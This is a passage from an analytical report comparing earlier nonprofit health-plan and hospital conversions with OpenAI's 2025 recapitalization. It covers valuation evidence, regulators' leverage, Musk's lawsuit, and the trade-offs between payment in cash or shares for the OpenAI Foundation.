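Assets are a poor guide to a hospital's price, however. A large building with many empty beds may have cost a lot but earn little. When Gertler and Kuan accounted for differences in financial performance, the gap disappeared. For-profit buyers paid as much for a nonprofit hospital as for a similar for-profit one. Nonprofit sellers did give discounts to other nonprofits, perhaps because they expected those buyers to continue their work.

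Equal prices do not rule out underpayment. If a nonprofit earns little because it is badly run or treats many people who cannot pay, a commercial buyer may raise its profits. Competition should then force the buyer to pay extra for that potential. Gertler and Kuan found no such premium and concluded that buyers regard nonprofits as equally efficient. But prices could also have been equal if nonprofits were less efficient and buyers kept all the gains from improving them.

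Sloan and colleagues found some evidence of such gains in Tennessee, where profit margins at nonprofit hospitals rose by about five percentage points after they became for-profit, on a measure that included interest and depreciation. On a measure that excluded them, the rise was about two points and not statistically significant. The Carolina forecasts already included the smaller improvement and still showed low returns for most buyers. Gertler and Kuan found that nonprofits did not overpay when they bought for-profit hospitals, which suggests that their managers could judge a price. Together these findings make widespread underpayment unlikely, but some charities may have missed out on part of the potential gains.

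Leone, Van Horn and Wedig (2005), in *Abnormal returns and the regulation of nonprofit hospital sales and conversions*, approached the question through buyers' share prices. Their method, an event study, measures how investors react to news of a purchase:

abnormal return = actual return − return expected from movements in the wider market

If a hospital company's shares rise 3% on a day when investors would have expected 1% based on the market's movement, the abnormal return is 2%. A positive abnormal return when a company announces that it is buying a nonprofit hospital suggests that investors think it got a good deal. The charity may have sold too cheaply, or investors may expect the buyer to run the hospital better.

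Comparing purchases before and after states began regulating them helps separate these explanations. If buyers had been gaining from low prices, and regulation raised those prices, their abnormal returns should fall. Gains from better management could continue, because a buyer who pays a fair price can still improve the hospital. The comparison is imperfect because other changes in the hospital business could affect investors' reactions at the same time.

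Event studies can also miss bargains that are small relative to the buyer. Suppose a chain worth $10 billion buys a hospital worth $100 million for $50 million. The charity loses $50 million, but the chain's shares should rise by only 0.5%, which is hard to distinguish from daily price movements. Sale prices and earnings give a more direct measure of what a charity lost.

### How much of the undervaluation survives

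The best-known insurer cases come from advocates, who had good reason to publicize the worst deals. Consumers Union, now called Consumer Reports, was responsible for both the magazine article and the list of recoveries, and Community Catalyst campaigned on the same issue. Fourteen Blue Cross and Blue Shield plans had converted by 2003, according to *An Economic Analysis of Health Plan Conversions* (Beaulieu, 2004), so a few famous cases can't establish the average loss. Conversions that regulators refused, such as CareFirst's in Maryland, have no final price to examine. This biased selection affects how common we should think large losses were, but not whether PacifiCare's charity was underpaid.

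Another objection is that a higher market value later does not necessarily show that the charity's old business was underpriced. Selling new shares raises a company's value by bringing in cash. The company may also grow, find better managers or benefit from a rising stock market.

Beaulieu distinguishes value that a conversion creates from value that it moves from one group to another. A health plan creates value when it develops a better product or cuts waste, and transfers value when it raises profits by ending a subsidy for unprofitable patients. This distinction helps in judging whether a conversion benefits the public, but it does not determine the fair price, because an informed buyer would pay for any extra profit it expected, including profit from dropping a subsidy. A charity is therefore entitled to some of the gains that its buyer could foresee, but not to those that came from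 later investment or luck.

A rough test is to assume that three-quarters of each HMO's later value came from things the charity could not have charged for. The remaining quarter is then an estimate of fair value at conversion:

| Health plan | Price set at conversion | A quarter of later value | Share of that value paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PacifiCare | $0.36 million | $11.25 million | 3% |
| Greater Delaware Valley | $0.1 million | $5 million | 2% |
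| Group Health Plan of Greater St. Louis | $4 million | $10 million | 40% |
| Family Health Plan | $38 million | $33.75 million | 113% |

Family Health Plan no longer looks underpriced. In the other three conversions, the charity still received between 2% and 40% of fair value. The three-quarters figure is arbitrary, but even a much larger deduction could not explain the prices of PacifiCare and Greater Delaware Valley.

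The duty to provide charity care can justify a low price, especially for hospitals. Nine of the ten Carolina agreements guaranteed either a minimum amount of free care or care for residents of a certain area, whatever their ability to pay. At one hospital, the cash price was 4.4 times yearly earnings, but Sloan and colleagues put the full price at 8.9 times earnings, about twice as much, after counting the buyer's long-term obligations.

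Such duties matter only if the buyer must keep them. *Corporate Behavior When Running the Firm for Stakeholders* (Herpfer, Lin and Maturana, 2024) used changes in state conversion laws to study what happens when hospitals become for-profit. It found that a for-profit orientation reduced spending on emergency rooms and on patients covered by Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. Nearby nonprofit hospitals had more emergency visits and higher costs, which suggests that some of the burden moved to them. If a contract allows such cuts, the buyer shouldn't also get a discount for promising charity care.

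Sloan and colleagues found no general reduction in care for the poor, and the share of patients on Medicaid rose after the conversions they examined. But their samples were small, and many of the hospitals had converted only recently. The newer study also uses law changes, which makes it easier to separate the effects of ownership from those of a hospital's earlier financial trouble. Its findings are a good reason not to treat all of a hospital's later profits as value the original appraiser overlooked.

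The size of the undervaluation varied greatly with the kind of sale. In three of the four early HMO cases, the loss was at least 60% even after a generous allowance for later gains. Rival bids helped raise the price at Health Net and in Colorado. The first figure for Health Net was 65% below what charity eventually received, counting only the cash, and the first figure in Colorado was 35% below. Neither price study found that hospitals typically sold to commercial buyers at a discount. Large losses seem to have been most likely when insiders could buy shares, nobody tested the price with other buyers and regulators accepted a narrow valuation.

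### Whether the health precedents apply to OpenAI

On 9 April 2025, a coalition of California charities and labor groups used the health conversions as a model for what the state should demand of OpenAI. In San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), they asked California's attorney general to stop the restructuring until he had addressed their concerns. They wanted a valuation that included the nonprofit's control of OpenAI and came to at least $97.4 billion, the amount Elon Musk had bid. They also wanted the assets to go to charities fully independent of the company.

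The heads of The California Endowment and The California Wellness Foundation signed. The Blue Cross and Health Net conversions created their foundations, so they have relevant experience but are also likely to favor the same solution.

In its reply of 15 May, OpenAI said the comparison "misses the mark" because the nonprofit was not planning to convert. The company also argued that the earlier cases relied on laws that didn't apply to it, citing California's statute on nonprofits that operate or control health facilities.

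Part of this reply was fair. The petition attacked the December 2024 plan to end nonprofit control, which OpenAI had dropped ten days before it replied. OpenAI was also right that the health-facility statute doesn't cover an AI lab. But the two main California precedents didn't depend on that statute, which the state passed in 1996, after Health Net had converted and Blue Cross had offered to commit all its assets to charity. Both cases rested on the wider rule that charitable property must stay in charitable use, though the Department of Corporations also had power over health plans that the attorney general lacks over OpenAI.

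The claim that no conversion was taking place is weaker still, because California eventually rejected much the same argument from Blue Cross, whose nonprofit survived and kept 80% of WellPoint. The state accepted the argument in 1992 but later required the nonprofit to give its whole stake to charitable foundations. The precedent shows that a state can still investigate when a nonprofit survives with a large stake, though it does not prove that OpenAI's plan was unlawful.

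A hospital's price is easier to test than OpenAI's. The hospital's past earnings give appraisers a starting point, and buyers can compare its price with those from hundreds of other sales. Gertler and Kuan counted 1,361 hospital sales between 1995 and 1999. OpenAI was losing money when it recapitalized, and no similar lab had sold a residual claim on profits above a cap. The reassuring evidence from hospitals has little bearing on OpenAI because it comes from a market with information that OpenAI's appraisers lacked.

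The early HMOs are a closer match on this point. They were growing quickly, and much of their value lay in assets that didn't appear in a count of their property. OpenAI's value also depends on its researchers, models, brand and future position. But investors had already priced OpenAI in several funding rounds, so its appraisers were unlikely to miss 99% of the company's value, as happened with PacifiCare. They were more likely to make mistakes in dividing that value between the nonprofit and the investors.

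This difference matters because the OpenAI nonprofit took shares instead of cash. A charity that sells a hospital for half its value permanently loses the other half, but a charity that takes 26% of a company benefits from any later rise in the share price, even if everyone undervalued the company at first. Health Net's foundation benefited in the same way from its 80% stake. But shares don't protect a charity that accepts too small a percentage. If the OpenAI nonprofit should have received 35%, for example, its shortfall would grow as the company's value rose.

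The health cases also give reason to distrust early proposals. As a share of the company, the $30 billion reported for OpenAI's nonprofit in January 2025 was 27% to 65% smaller than the 26% stake it finally received. That is similar to the gaps at Health Net and in Colorado, although OpenAI never made the $30 billion a formal public offer. The first figure was a poor guide to what the nonprofit could get, but the increase doesn't show that 26% was enough. Colorado's foundation also received much more than it was first offered, and the terms of its sale may still have discouraged a better offer.

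## What gives regulators leverage, and what weakens it

Blue Cross of California raised its offer from $100 million to $3.2 billion after a regulator who could enforce his decision rejected the smaller sum. OpenAI faced two attorneys general who couldn't veto its recapitalization but could sue over it. These powers are very different in law, but a company in a hurry may respond to them in much the same way.

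### Where bargaining power comes from

Regulators have the most leverage when the law forbids a deal until they approve it. The company then has to prove that the deal meets the law's standards, and the parties can't close if the regulator does nothing. Between 2002 and 2004, insurance commissioners in Kansas, Maryland and Washington State used such laws to stop Blue Cross conversions.

If no law requires the attorney general's approval, the attorney general can still sue over the charitable assets, but has to persuade a judge that the directors broke their duties or accepted too little for the assets. Unlike a veto, this option remains after a deal has closed, and Kentucky and Ohio both pursued charitable assets at that stage.

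Both powers grow when the parties are short of time. Premera, a nonprofit Blue Cross insurer in Washington State, had to pay the consultants who reviewed its conversion for the state. Spokane Journal of Business' *Premera decries mounting conversion expenses* reported that the company had spent more than $6 million on them, with no end in sight. A regulator can win changes from a company in that position without refusing anything.

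Publicity helps regulators mainly by prompting other people to act. Voters complain to legislators, who can change the law during a review, and directors may drop terms they would have defended in private.

The company's need for money also gives regulators leverage. Investors want the company's ownership of its business to be undisputed. If a state might later claim part of the business for a charity, investors will pay less or demand the right to pull out, and a company listing its shares has to disclose the risk. An attorney general's promise not to object is therefore valuable to the company even where no law requires one.

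### The refusal of CareFirst

CareFirst was the nonprofit parent of the Blue Cross plans in Maryland, Delaware and the District of Columbia. In November 2001 it agreed to sell itself for $1.3 billion to WellPoint, the for-profit company that Blue Cross of California had created. Up to $850 million of the price would be WellPoint stock, and foundations in the three jurisdictions would receive the proceeds.

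Under a 1998 Maryland law, the state's insurance commissioner, Steven Larsen, could approve the sale only if he found it in the public interest. CareFirst had to show that a health foundation would receive fair value and that no charitable assets would go to insiders. Larsen's agency gathered ten expert reports, more than 85,000 pages of documents and over 100 hours of testimony (Maryland Insurance Administration, 2003). It held hearings around the state and posted the transcripts online. Community Catalyst's *Analyzing the CareFirst Decision* (2003) notes that many other states had held only one hearing.

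The agency found that CareFirst had held an auction without trying to get the highest price. The board had no valuation when it invited bids from the insurers WellPoint and Trigon. CareFirst let Trigon know that seats on the combined company's board were important, and never asked it to raise its opening offer. WellPoint started lower, and CareFirst guided it up until it matched Trigon, so Trigon's opening offer became the sale price. The agency concluded that CareFirst wanted a tie so that it could bargain over other matters, such as bonuses and the future role of its chief executive, William Jews. Credit Suisse First Boston, which arranged the sale and stood to earn $13 million if it closed, also advised the board that the price was fair.

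William Jews, CareFirst's chief executive, said the company would rely on regulators to ensure that it got fair value. Steven Larsen, Maryland's insurance commissioner, thought this unreasonable. A state's appraiser can catch a low price, but only competition between buyers can show the most that any of them would pay.

Larsen's own appraiser, the investment firm Blackstone, used four methods in August 2002 and got values from $1.35 billion to $2.25 billion. After the share prices of similar insurers and CareFirst's own forecasts fell, Blackstone had settled on $1.45 billion to $1.65 billion by February 2003. WellPoint had by then raised its bid to $1.37 billion, all in cash, about 6% below the bottom of that range and 17% below the top. WellPoint's bankers criticized parts of Blackstone's method, then admitted using the same method to advise WellPoint. A note by the Maryland General Assembly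 cites higher independent valuations of $1.7 billion to $1.8 billion.

A 6% gap is small for a business appraisal, and WellPoint could have closed it by adding $80 million. Larsen anticipated this and treated Blackstone's range as a minimum. He said a bid within it might still fall short of market value because CareFirst had never held a proper auction. By then the other bidder, Trigon, was no longer available because Anthem had bought it.

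The payments to executives did more damage. CareFirst's board had asked for $68 million in bonuses and incentives for its managers, and WellPoint acknowledged that it would otherwise have paid that money for the company, so the foundations would in effect have paid the bonuses. When the terms became public in March 2002, the legislature changed the law while Larsen was still reviewing the deal. According to California Healthline's *Maryland Legislators OK ‘Strict Conditions’ for Carefirst/WellPoint Deal*, the new law required WellPoint to pay in cash and banned bonuses that depended on closing. It also let Larsen revoke CareFirst's Maryland licence if the company tried to escape a refusal by moving its assets to the District of Columbia and converting there.

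In January 2003 the companies dropped the merger bonuses and WellPoint raised its offer by $70 million (ThinkAdvisor, *WellPoint Sweetens CareFirst Offer*, 2003). But they replaced the executives' severance rights with retention bonuses of the same size. Larsen found that these also broke the new law, which alone would have been enough to block the deal.

WellPoint refused to give Larsen its pricing and underwriting standards, even in confidence, so he couldn't tell how far premiums might rise. Because the companies had the burden of proof, he could count the missing data against them. An attorney general whose approval wasn't required by law might have spent months in court trying to get the same documents.

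Larsen rejected the sale on 5 March 2003, and WellPoint decided not to appeal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *WellPoint Won’t Appeal Maryland Rejection* (2003). The legislature then replaced much of CareFirst's board and barred it from converting for five years. In response, the national Blue Cross association sued to take away CareFirst's trademark, then settled in June, according to KFF Health News' *Judge Approves Agreement Allowing CareFirst To Continue To Use Blue Cross*. Regulators who oversee the same company can weaken each other if they disagree. In October the District of Columbia's insurance commissioner ordered CareFirst to ignore the Maryland law, according to Capital News Service's *Maryland, District Battle Over CareFirst's Future* (2003).

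The refusal cost the three jurisdictions a $1.37 billion endowment, but they kept a nonprofit insurer that they thought was worth more. Larsen was able to refuse because CareFirst was financially healthy. CareFirst had argued that it needed outside capital to compete, but his experts found that it could pay for everything it needed except buying other insurers.

### Kansas, Washington and North Carolina

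A regulator with an approval law can refuse a deal even when the price is fair. In February 2002, Kansas's insurance commissioner, Kathleen Sebelius, blocked Anthem's $190 million purchase of the state's Blue Cross plan. She found the payment fair to policyholders, but expected premiums to rise at least 6% more than they otherwise would and the plan's financial reserves to fall by more than half. A trial court overturned her decision. The Kansas Supreme Court restored it in August 2003 in *Blue Cross & Blue Shield of Kansas, Inc. v. Praeger*, holding that she could protect the public even if the plan would still meet the legal minimums, and Anthem abandoned the purchase. The plan had given up its nonprofit status in 1992 and paid about $75 million to end its charitable obligations, so Sebelius's power came from insurance law rather than charity law.

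Premera offered two foundations all the initial stock of its new parent company, and the foundations expected to raise $500 million to $700 million by selling it. Washington's commissioner, Mike Kreidler, still refused the plan in July 2004, and Alaska's regulator did the same ten days later. Kreidler found that Premera would keep too much control over the foundation in his state, and that limits on selling the stock would reduce its value. *Not in the Public Interest* (2013), by Consumer Reports, an advocacy group that testified in the case, says he also expected premiums to rise in some markets.

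Kazel (2004) reported that Premera had spent about $35 million on its attempt to convert. Premera then argued in court that Kreidler could refuse only if the conversion would harm competition or leave Premera unable to register as an insurer. In *Premera v. Kreidler* (2006), the Court of Appeals of Washington called the result absurd, since Kreidler would have to approve a conversion that harmed the public in almost any other way.

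In North Carolina, the power to refuse a conversion seems to have worked without anyone using it. A 1998 law required the state's Blue Cross plan to get approval from both the insurance commissioner and the attorney general, according to ThinkAdvisor's *North Carolina Blue Files Conversion Plan* (2002). Blue Cross withdrew its proposal in July 2003, after spending 18 months and $18 million on it. *Blue Cross wasn't only one singing the blues* reports that the company feared caps on executive pay and limits on premium increases. State regulators, however, complained that the company had never properly explained how conversion would affect rates and access to care, INDY Week found.

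By July 2004, 16 Blue Cross plans had converted, three had been refused and one had withdrawn, according to The Spokesman-Review. All four failures came in the previous two and a half years. By then regulators could learn from a refusal as well as from completed deals, and Community Catalyst describes Larsen borrowing Sebelius's approach of studying the effect on patients. The companies may also have left their weakest cases until last. The veto did not stop conversions in general, but it mattered when a commissioner was willing to examine one company closely and accept that it would stay as it was.

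### When conditions drive a buyer away

California's attorney general could veto hospital sales, and one case shows how that power can go wrong. The Daughters of Charity, a Catholic order, ran six California hospitals that were losing roughly $10 million a month. In 2014 their nonprofit health system agreed to sell them to Prime Healthcare, a for-profit chain, in a deal worth more than $800 million, mostly debts and pension obligations that Prime would take on.

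Attorney General Kamala Harris approved the sale in February 2015, but with strict conditions. Prime had offered to keep the hospitals open for five years, but she required it to run most of them as full hospitals with emergency care for ten years. Prime withdrew the following month and blamed the conditions.

Later in 2015 Harris approved a deal with BlueMountain, a hedge fund, which put in money and took over management. The system, renamed Verity, went bankrupt in 2018. One of its Los Angeles hospitals, St. Vincent, closed in January 2020, and later that year Prime bought another, St. Francis, out of the bankruptcy.

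Prime might also have closed hospitals once its five years were up, and Verity's later managers made their own mistakes, so the closure can't be blamed on Harris alone. But her position was much weaker than Larsen's. CareFirst could carry on without a buyer, while the Daughters' hospitals were running out of money, so every month of delay hurt the patients she was trying to protect. A regulator's demands stop being credible once losing the deal would be worse for the charity than accepting it.

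### What California and Delaware could threaten

California and Delaware had only general charity law to use against OpenAI. Neither had a statute requiring approval of an AI lab's conversion, so OpenAI didn't have to prove that its plan was in the public interest. If the states had objected, they would have had to sue, and a judge might have deferred to the nonprofit's directors.

OpenAI's investors gave regulators much of the leverage they otherwise lacked. In March 2025 the company announced a funding round of up to $40 billion led by SoftBank, the Japanese investment group. SoftBank disclosed that it could cut the total to $20 billion if OpenAI hadn't restructured by the end of the year. Money from the previous round also depended on a restructuring. A state lawsuit that delayed the restructuring into January 2026 could therefore have cost OpenAI $20 billion, even if the states eventually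 lost.

The states also had the public's attention. In September 2025, Attorneys General Bonta and Jennings wrote an open letter to OpenAI about deaths linked to chatbots and raised safety as part of their review. After that, OpenAI would have found it awkward to take investors' money over the open opposition of two states, and harder to list on the stock market later.

But the SoftBank deadline also put pressure on the states. The nonprofit's wealth was almost entirely its claim on the business, so the charity would have lost wealth too if a lawsuit had kept OpenAI from raising enough capital while its rivals kept spending. OpenAI was in far better financial shape than the Daughters' hospitals but, unlike CareFirst, it couldn't pay for its plans from its own earnings.

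Litigation would have been expensive and uncertain for the states too. No court had valued a residual claim on an AI lab, and a loss would have left the states with no concessions. OpenAI had also become politically active. According to CalMatters, it increased its spending on lobbying Congress sevenfold in 2024 and hired its first lobbyists to oppose AI bills in Sacramento.

The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that OpenAI executives had discussed moving out of California as a last resort if the state blocked the restructuring. OpenAI denied having any such plan. On the day the deal closed, Altman said he had told Bonta that the company would not threaten to leave if the state sued.

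Moving out of California would have given OpenAI little legal protection. Its charitable assets would have stayed charitable, California could still have pursued claims over past conduct, and Delaware's authority didn't depend on where the offices were. The main risk to California was economic. The state taxes residents' gains from shares at up to 13.3%, so if OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, sold his stake of almost $30 billion while living there, he could owe about $4 billion. Maryland had dealt with a similar risk from CareFirst by law, while California Attorney General Rob Bonta used a contract and listed OpenAI's commitment to stay among the concessions he had won.

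### What the states can take credit for

| Issue | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the company | Nonprofit loses oversight | Foundation appoints and removes the directors |
| Profit caps | Removed | Removed |
| Nonprofit's payment | Shares, amount not stated | 26% of the shares and a warrant |
| Safety and location | No published commitments to the states | Commitments to both states on safety, and to California on staying |

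The states probably deserve the most credit for the change on control. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that their lawyers argued OpenAI's public mission had to survive the restructuring, and that Bret Taylor, OpenAI's chair, acknowledged changing the plan in discussion with them. OpenAI's behavior supports Taylor's account, though companies have a reason to flatter regulators who have just let a deal through. OpenAI closed the deal only after both states had agreed not to object, but while Musk's lawsuit was still awaiting trial.

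Former employees and charities had helped the states by supplying legal arguments and publicity, and Musk's lawsuit had made the original plan look riskier. These outside parties could embarrass OpenAI or slow it down, but they couldn't give investors the assurance that the states could.

The states' effect on the nonprofit's payment is harder to judge. The nonprofit's stake grew during their review, but OpenAI was also bargaining with Microsoft at the time. OpenAI probably gave up little by promising to stay in California, if it is right that it never planned to leave. Investors got what they most wanted, because both plans removed the profit caps. The states appear to have used most of their leverage to win concessions on control and safety, which OpenAI could most easily make without reducing what its investors could earn.

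### Why private parties can rarely enforce a charity's duties

If an attorney general settles for too little, almost nobody else can take over the case. In California, those who can sue over a breach of charitable trust include the charity, its directors and officers, anyone with a contractual or property interest in the assets, and anyone the attorney general authorizes. Ordinary donors usually can't sue because they kept no interest in the money they gave, and members of the public can't because their interest is the same as everyone else's.

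The rule protects charities from repeated lawsuits by disappointed donors, political opponents and competitors. But it also makes the beneficiaries depend on one elected official, who may be short of money or reluctant to take on a large employer.

Elon Musk was a donor, a co-founder and a competitor, so he illustrates both sides of this argument. He sued in California state court in February 2024, dropped that case in June and filed a broader one in federal court in August. He accused Altman and Brockman of deceiving him and turning a charity into a business for their own benefit, and later added Microsoft as a defendant. In April 2025 Bonta's office declined to join the case, saying it did not see how the lawsuit served the public.

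Musk had asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have stopped the conversion until the court decided the case. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused on 4 March 2025 because he had not shown that he was likely to win. She considered it a close question whether his donations had created a charitable trust, and she offered an early trial on the core claims. She scheduled it for spring 2026, several months after SoftBank's deadline.

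By then the main claims were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment (profiting unfairly at the charity's expense). Musk was seeking as much as $134 billion. On 18 May 2026 a nine-person jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that he had sued too late. The jury's role was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding the same day and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

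The jury decided that Musk had sued OpenAI too late under the statute of limitations, which gave him three years. Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026) reports that the jury found he had known of OpenAI's restructuring plans as early as 2021. His case began in 2024.

Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. His chances look poor. Gonzalez Rogers said that the timing was a question of fact, on which appeals courts usually defer to a jury, and that she had been ready to dismiss the case "on the spot", according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026).

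The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) shows that the verdict form asked only about the time limit. Musk is therefore right that the jury did not clear OpenAI, but wrong to treat the verdict as proof that someone stole a charity. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that OpenAI's lawyers had argued his donations were too unspecific to create a charitable trust. That question is still open, along with whether anyone broke such a trust and whether the nonprofit received fair value in 2025.

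The time limit that defeated Musk's lawsuit does not apply to the state. California law generally gives the attorney general ten years to sue over charitable assets, so a claim about the October 2025 deal could be timely until 2035. Bonta's promise not to object is a much bigger obstacle, although the promise depends on OpenAI having told him the truth.

### Attempts to change the law

Maryland's legislature strengthened its conversion law while the CareFirst deal was pending. In 2025, California Assemblymember Diane Papan tried something similar with AB 501, a bill that would have stopped a nonprofit AI developer such as OpenAI from converting to a for-profit company. In April she replaced the whole text with provisions about liens on aircraft, so the attorneys general had to negotiate under existing law.

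Opponents of the recapitalization then proposed a ballot initiative in late 2025 that would have created a state board to review conversions by research charities, with power over deals that had already closed. Such an initiative needs about 546,000 valid signatures to qualify in California. Even if voters passed one, investors who had bought shares under the new structure would probably challenge it in court.

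A law for future conversions would be easier to defend, and the health cases suggest what it should contain. Maryland's most useful provisions put the burden of proof on the company, banned payments to insiders and stopped the company from escaping to another jurisdiction. For an AI lab, the timing of the review matters as much as these provisions. Before either state had finished examining OpenAI's plan, the company had accepted money that depended on a restructuring. If a lab had to get approval before signing such terms, it couldn't later present the regulator with a funding deadline it had created.

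## Taking payment in cash or in shares

Once a charity and a company agree on a price, they have to decide whether the company will pay in cash or in shares. Cash fixes the charity's gain on the day of the deal, and the charity can spread the money over many investments so that it no longer depends on the company doing well. Shares can make up for an appraisal that was too low, but the charity loses money if their price crashes.

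OpenAI could not have paid its nonprofit entirely in cash. The nonprofit's stake was worth $130 billion at closing, more than the $122 billion OpenAI raised in its largest funding round. But the nonprofit could have tried to negotiate a sale of some of its shares for cash. In October 2025 investors bought $6.6 billion of shares from OpenAI's employees at a $500 billion valuation, the same valuation used for the nonprofit's stake.

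The table compares three payments, each worth $130 billion at closing. It assumes that cash earns nothing and that later share issues reduce a 26% stake to 22%.

| OpenAI's later value | All cash | Half cash, half shares | All shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 billion | $130 billion | $98 billion | $66 billion |
| $590 billion | $130 billion | $130 billion | $130 billion |
| $1.25 trillion | $130 billion | $203 billion | $275 billion |
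| $5 trillion | $130 billion | $615 billion | $1.1 trillion |

At the November 2026 valuation of $1.25 trillion, taking shares was about $145 billion ahead of taking cash. Holding only shares may still have been imprudent, because even large, profitable companies can lose value quickly. Novo Nordisk, a Danish drugmaker controlled by a charitable foundation, lost more than half its market value between mid-2024 and late 2025.

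### How the California foundations received their money

Blue Cross of California owned 80 million WellPoint shares when it converted in 1996. Every WellPoint shareholder received $10 in cash and two-thirds of a new share for each old one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *WellPoint Shareholders OK Blue Cross Merger*. For Blue Cross, that came to $800 million and about 53 million new shares. The Los Angeles Times' *WellPoint Announces Recapitalization Plan* put the combined endowment of the two planned charities at about $3 billion. If the WellPoint stake accounted for the whole endowment, slightly more than a quarter of it was cash and the new shares were worth about $41 each.

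The cash came from a WellPoint dividend, so the charity didn't need to find a buyer for its shares. Because Blue Cross owned 80% of WellPoint, only a fifth of the money went to other shareholders. All shareholders exchanged three old shares for two new ones, which left the charity's percentage unchanged. A dividend would be a much more expensive way to get cash to the OpenAI Foundation. With a 22% stake, the Foundation would receive $10 billion only if OpenAI paid out about $45 billion, and OpenAI was still losing money in 2025.

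The California HealthCare Foundation was responsible for selling the WellPoint shares gradually and passing 80% of the proceeds to The California Endowment. As Community Catalyst notes, the Endowment was a private foundation, while the HealthCare Foundation was a 501(c)(4) organization, a type of nonprofit that faces no federal limit on owning a business. That difference probably explains why the shares went to the HealthCare Foundation.

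The foundation couldn't use its majority to run WellPoint because the national Blue Cross association, which owns the brand, restricts how much of a licensed company one shareholder may control. The foundation therefore put most of its shares in a voting trust, which limited how it could vote them, and had to sell shares in stages over about five years. A deadline like this stops a charity from holding its shares indefinitely, but buyers also know that the charity has to sell. WellPoint's share price rose strongly in the late 1990s, so the later sales earned more than an immediate sale would have. The usual figure of $3.2 billion is the assets' value around the time of the transfer, not the amount the foundations eventually realised.

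Colorado's Blue Cross plan considered paying in shares and in cash. It first offered two foundations all the stock of a new holding company. After community representatives objected to parts of that proposal in 1997, it offered one foundation the net proceeds of a public share offering instead. The foundation would have received cash without having to decide when to sell shares. Blue Cross abandoned the offering and later sold itself to Anthem.

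### What dilution has done to the Foundation's stake

When a company issues new shares to others, and they make up a fraction n of the enlarged total, an existing holder is left with:

new percentage = old percentage × (1 − n)

If a shareholder owns 26% of a company and buys none of the new shares it issues, its stake falls to 23.4% when those shares make up 10% of the new total. It falls to 21.1% after a second issue whose shares also make up 10% of the new total.

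A stake can shrink as a percentage without losing value. In its 2026 round, OpenAI was valued at $730 billion before the new money and $852 billion after it. The new investors paid $122 billion for 14.3% of the company, which would have cut a 26% stake to 22.3%. That stake would have been worth about $190 billion both before and after the round. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), published when the first $110 billion was in place, accordingly put the Foundation's stake at more than $180 billion.

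Dilution does cost the Foundation money when the company sells shares too cheaply. Suppose OpenAI had really been worth $1 trillion before that round. The new investors would have received shares worth about $161 billion for their $122 billion, and about $10 billion of their gain would have come from the Foundation. Shares that OpenAI gives to employees also dilute the Foundation's stake, but OpenAI receives work for them instead of cash.

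The Foundation probably holds between 22% and 24% of OpenAI, which has not published the percentage since closing. In May 2026 the company said the stake was worth about $200 billion, according to Quartz (2026), which would be 23.5% of OpenAI's $852 billion valuation. The difference from 22.3% may reflect rounding or Amazon's investment, $35 billion of which depended on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). If OpenAI hadn't yet issued the shares for that money, the Foundation would have had about 23.2%. A supposedly leaked list of shareholders doesn't establish the percentage, since it was labelled "estimated/reconstructed", according to The VC Corner's *OpenAI’s Cap Table Just Leaked* (2026). The $11 billion that Deutscher reported in November would lower the Foundation's share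 by only another 0.2 percentage points.

Public descriptions of the recapitalization mention no protection against dilution apart from whatever the warrant may add. Investors often negotiate a right to buy enough new shares in each funding round to keep their percentage, but the Foundation would have needed almost $32 billion to do so in the 2026 round. A guaranteed fixed percentage would cost the Foundation nothing, but other shareholders would bear all the dilution. A more realistic safeguard would be an independent check on the price of any large sale of shares to existing investors or insiders.

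The size of the Foundation's shareholding also affects its control. It appoints OpenAI's directors through special Class N shares, separate from its ordinary shares, so dilution doesn't remove that right. But shareholders can dismiss a director by a two-thirds vote, and Not for Private Gain points out that the Foundation's ordinary shares make this harder. If the Foundation holds 26% of the shares and votes against a dismissal, about 90% of the other shares must be voted in favor for it to pass. That falls to about 86% if the Foundation holds 22%, and to 67% if it has sold all its ordinary shares.

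### When the Foundation could sell

OpenAI has announced no special limit on sales by the Foundation, but private companies usually restrict share transfers by contract. Finding buyers for such a large holding would also be hard. OpenAI expects to list in the first half of 2027, and banks managing an offering normally ask existing shareholders not to sell for about 180 days afterwards.

Because the Foundation controls the company, US securities rules would then limit how many shares it could sell without registering the sale. Every three months, it could sell up to 1% of the company's shares or the average weekly trading volume, whichever is higher. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, 1% would be worth $12.5 billion. The Foundation could sell more through a registered offering.

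The Foundation's safety role also restricts when it can sell shares, because nobody may trade on important information that the market doesn't have. If its directors were about to halt a major model, the Foundation could not sell its shares before the news came out. It could avoid most of this problem by adopting a fixed selling plan at a time when it had no such information.

### The rules for private foundations

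US tax law divides charities into public charities and private foundations. A private foundation usually gets its money from one person, family or company and faces stricter rules, two of which matter most here.

A private foundation and its insiders together may generally own no more than 20% of a company's voting stock, or 35% if unrelated people control the company. The penalty for exceeding this limit starts at 10% of the excess holding and can rise to 200%. Congress adopted the limit in 1969, partly because wealthy families were using foundations to keep control of their companies.

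The other is a minimum payout, which requires a private foundation to spend about 5% of the value of its investment assets on charitable work each year. For the $167 billion that the OpenAI Foundation held at the end of 2025, that would be about $8.4 billion.

The OpenAI Foundation is outside both rules because, despite its name, it is a public charity. Ellen Aprill's *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* explains why it kept that status after the recapitalization, which some commentators thought had turned it into a private foundation. Aprill does have concerns about some of the rules that apply to both types. A charity commonly qualifies as public by showing that at least a third of its support over five years came from the public or government, with each large donor's gifts counting only in part. A charity with as little as 10% can qualify if other evidence shows that it serves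 the public.

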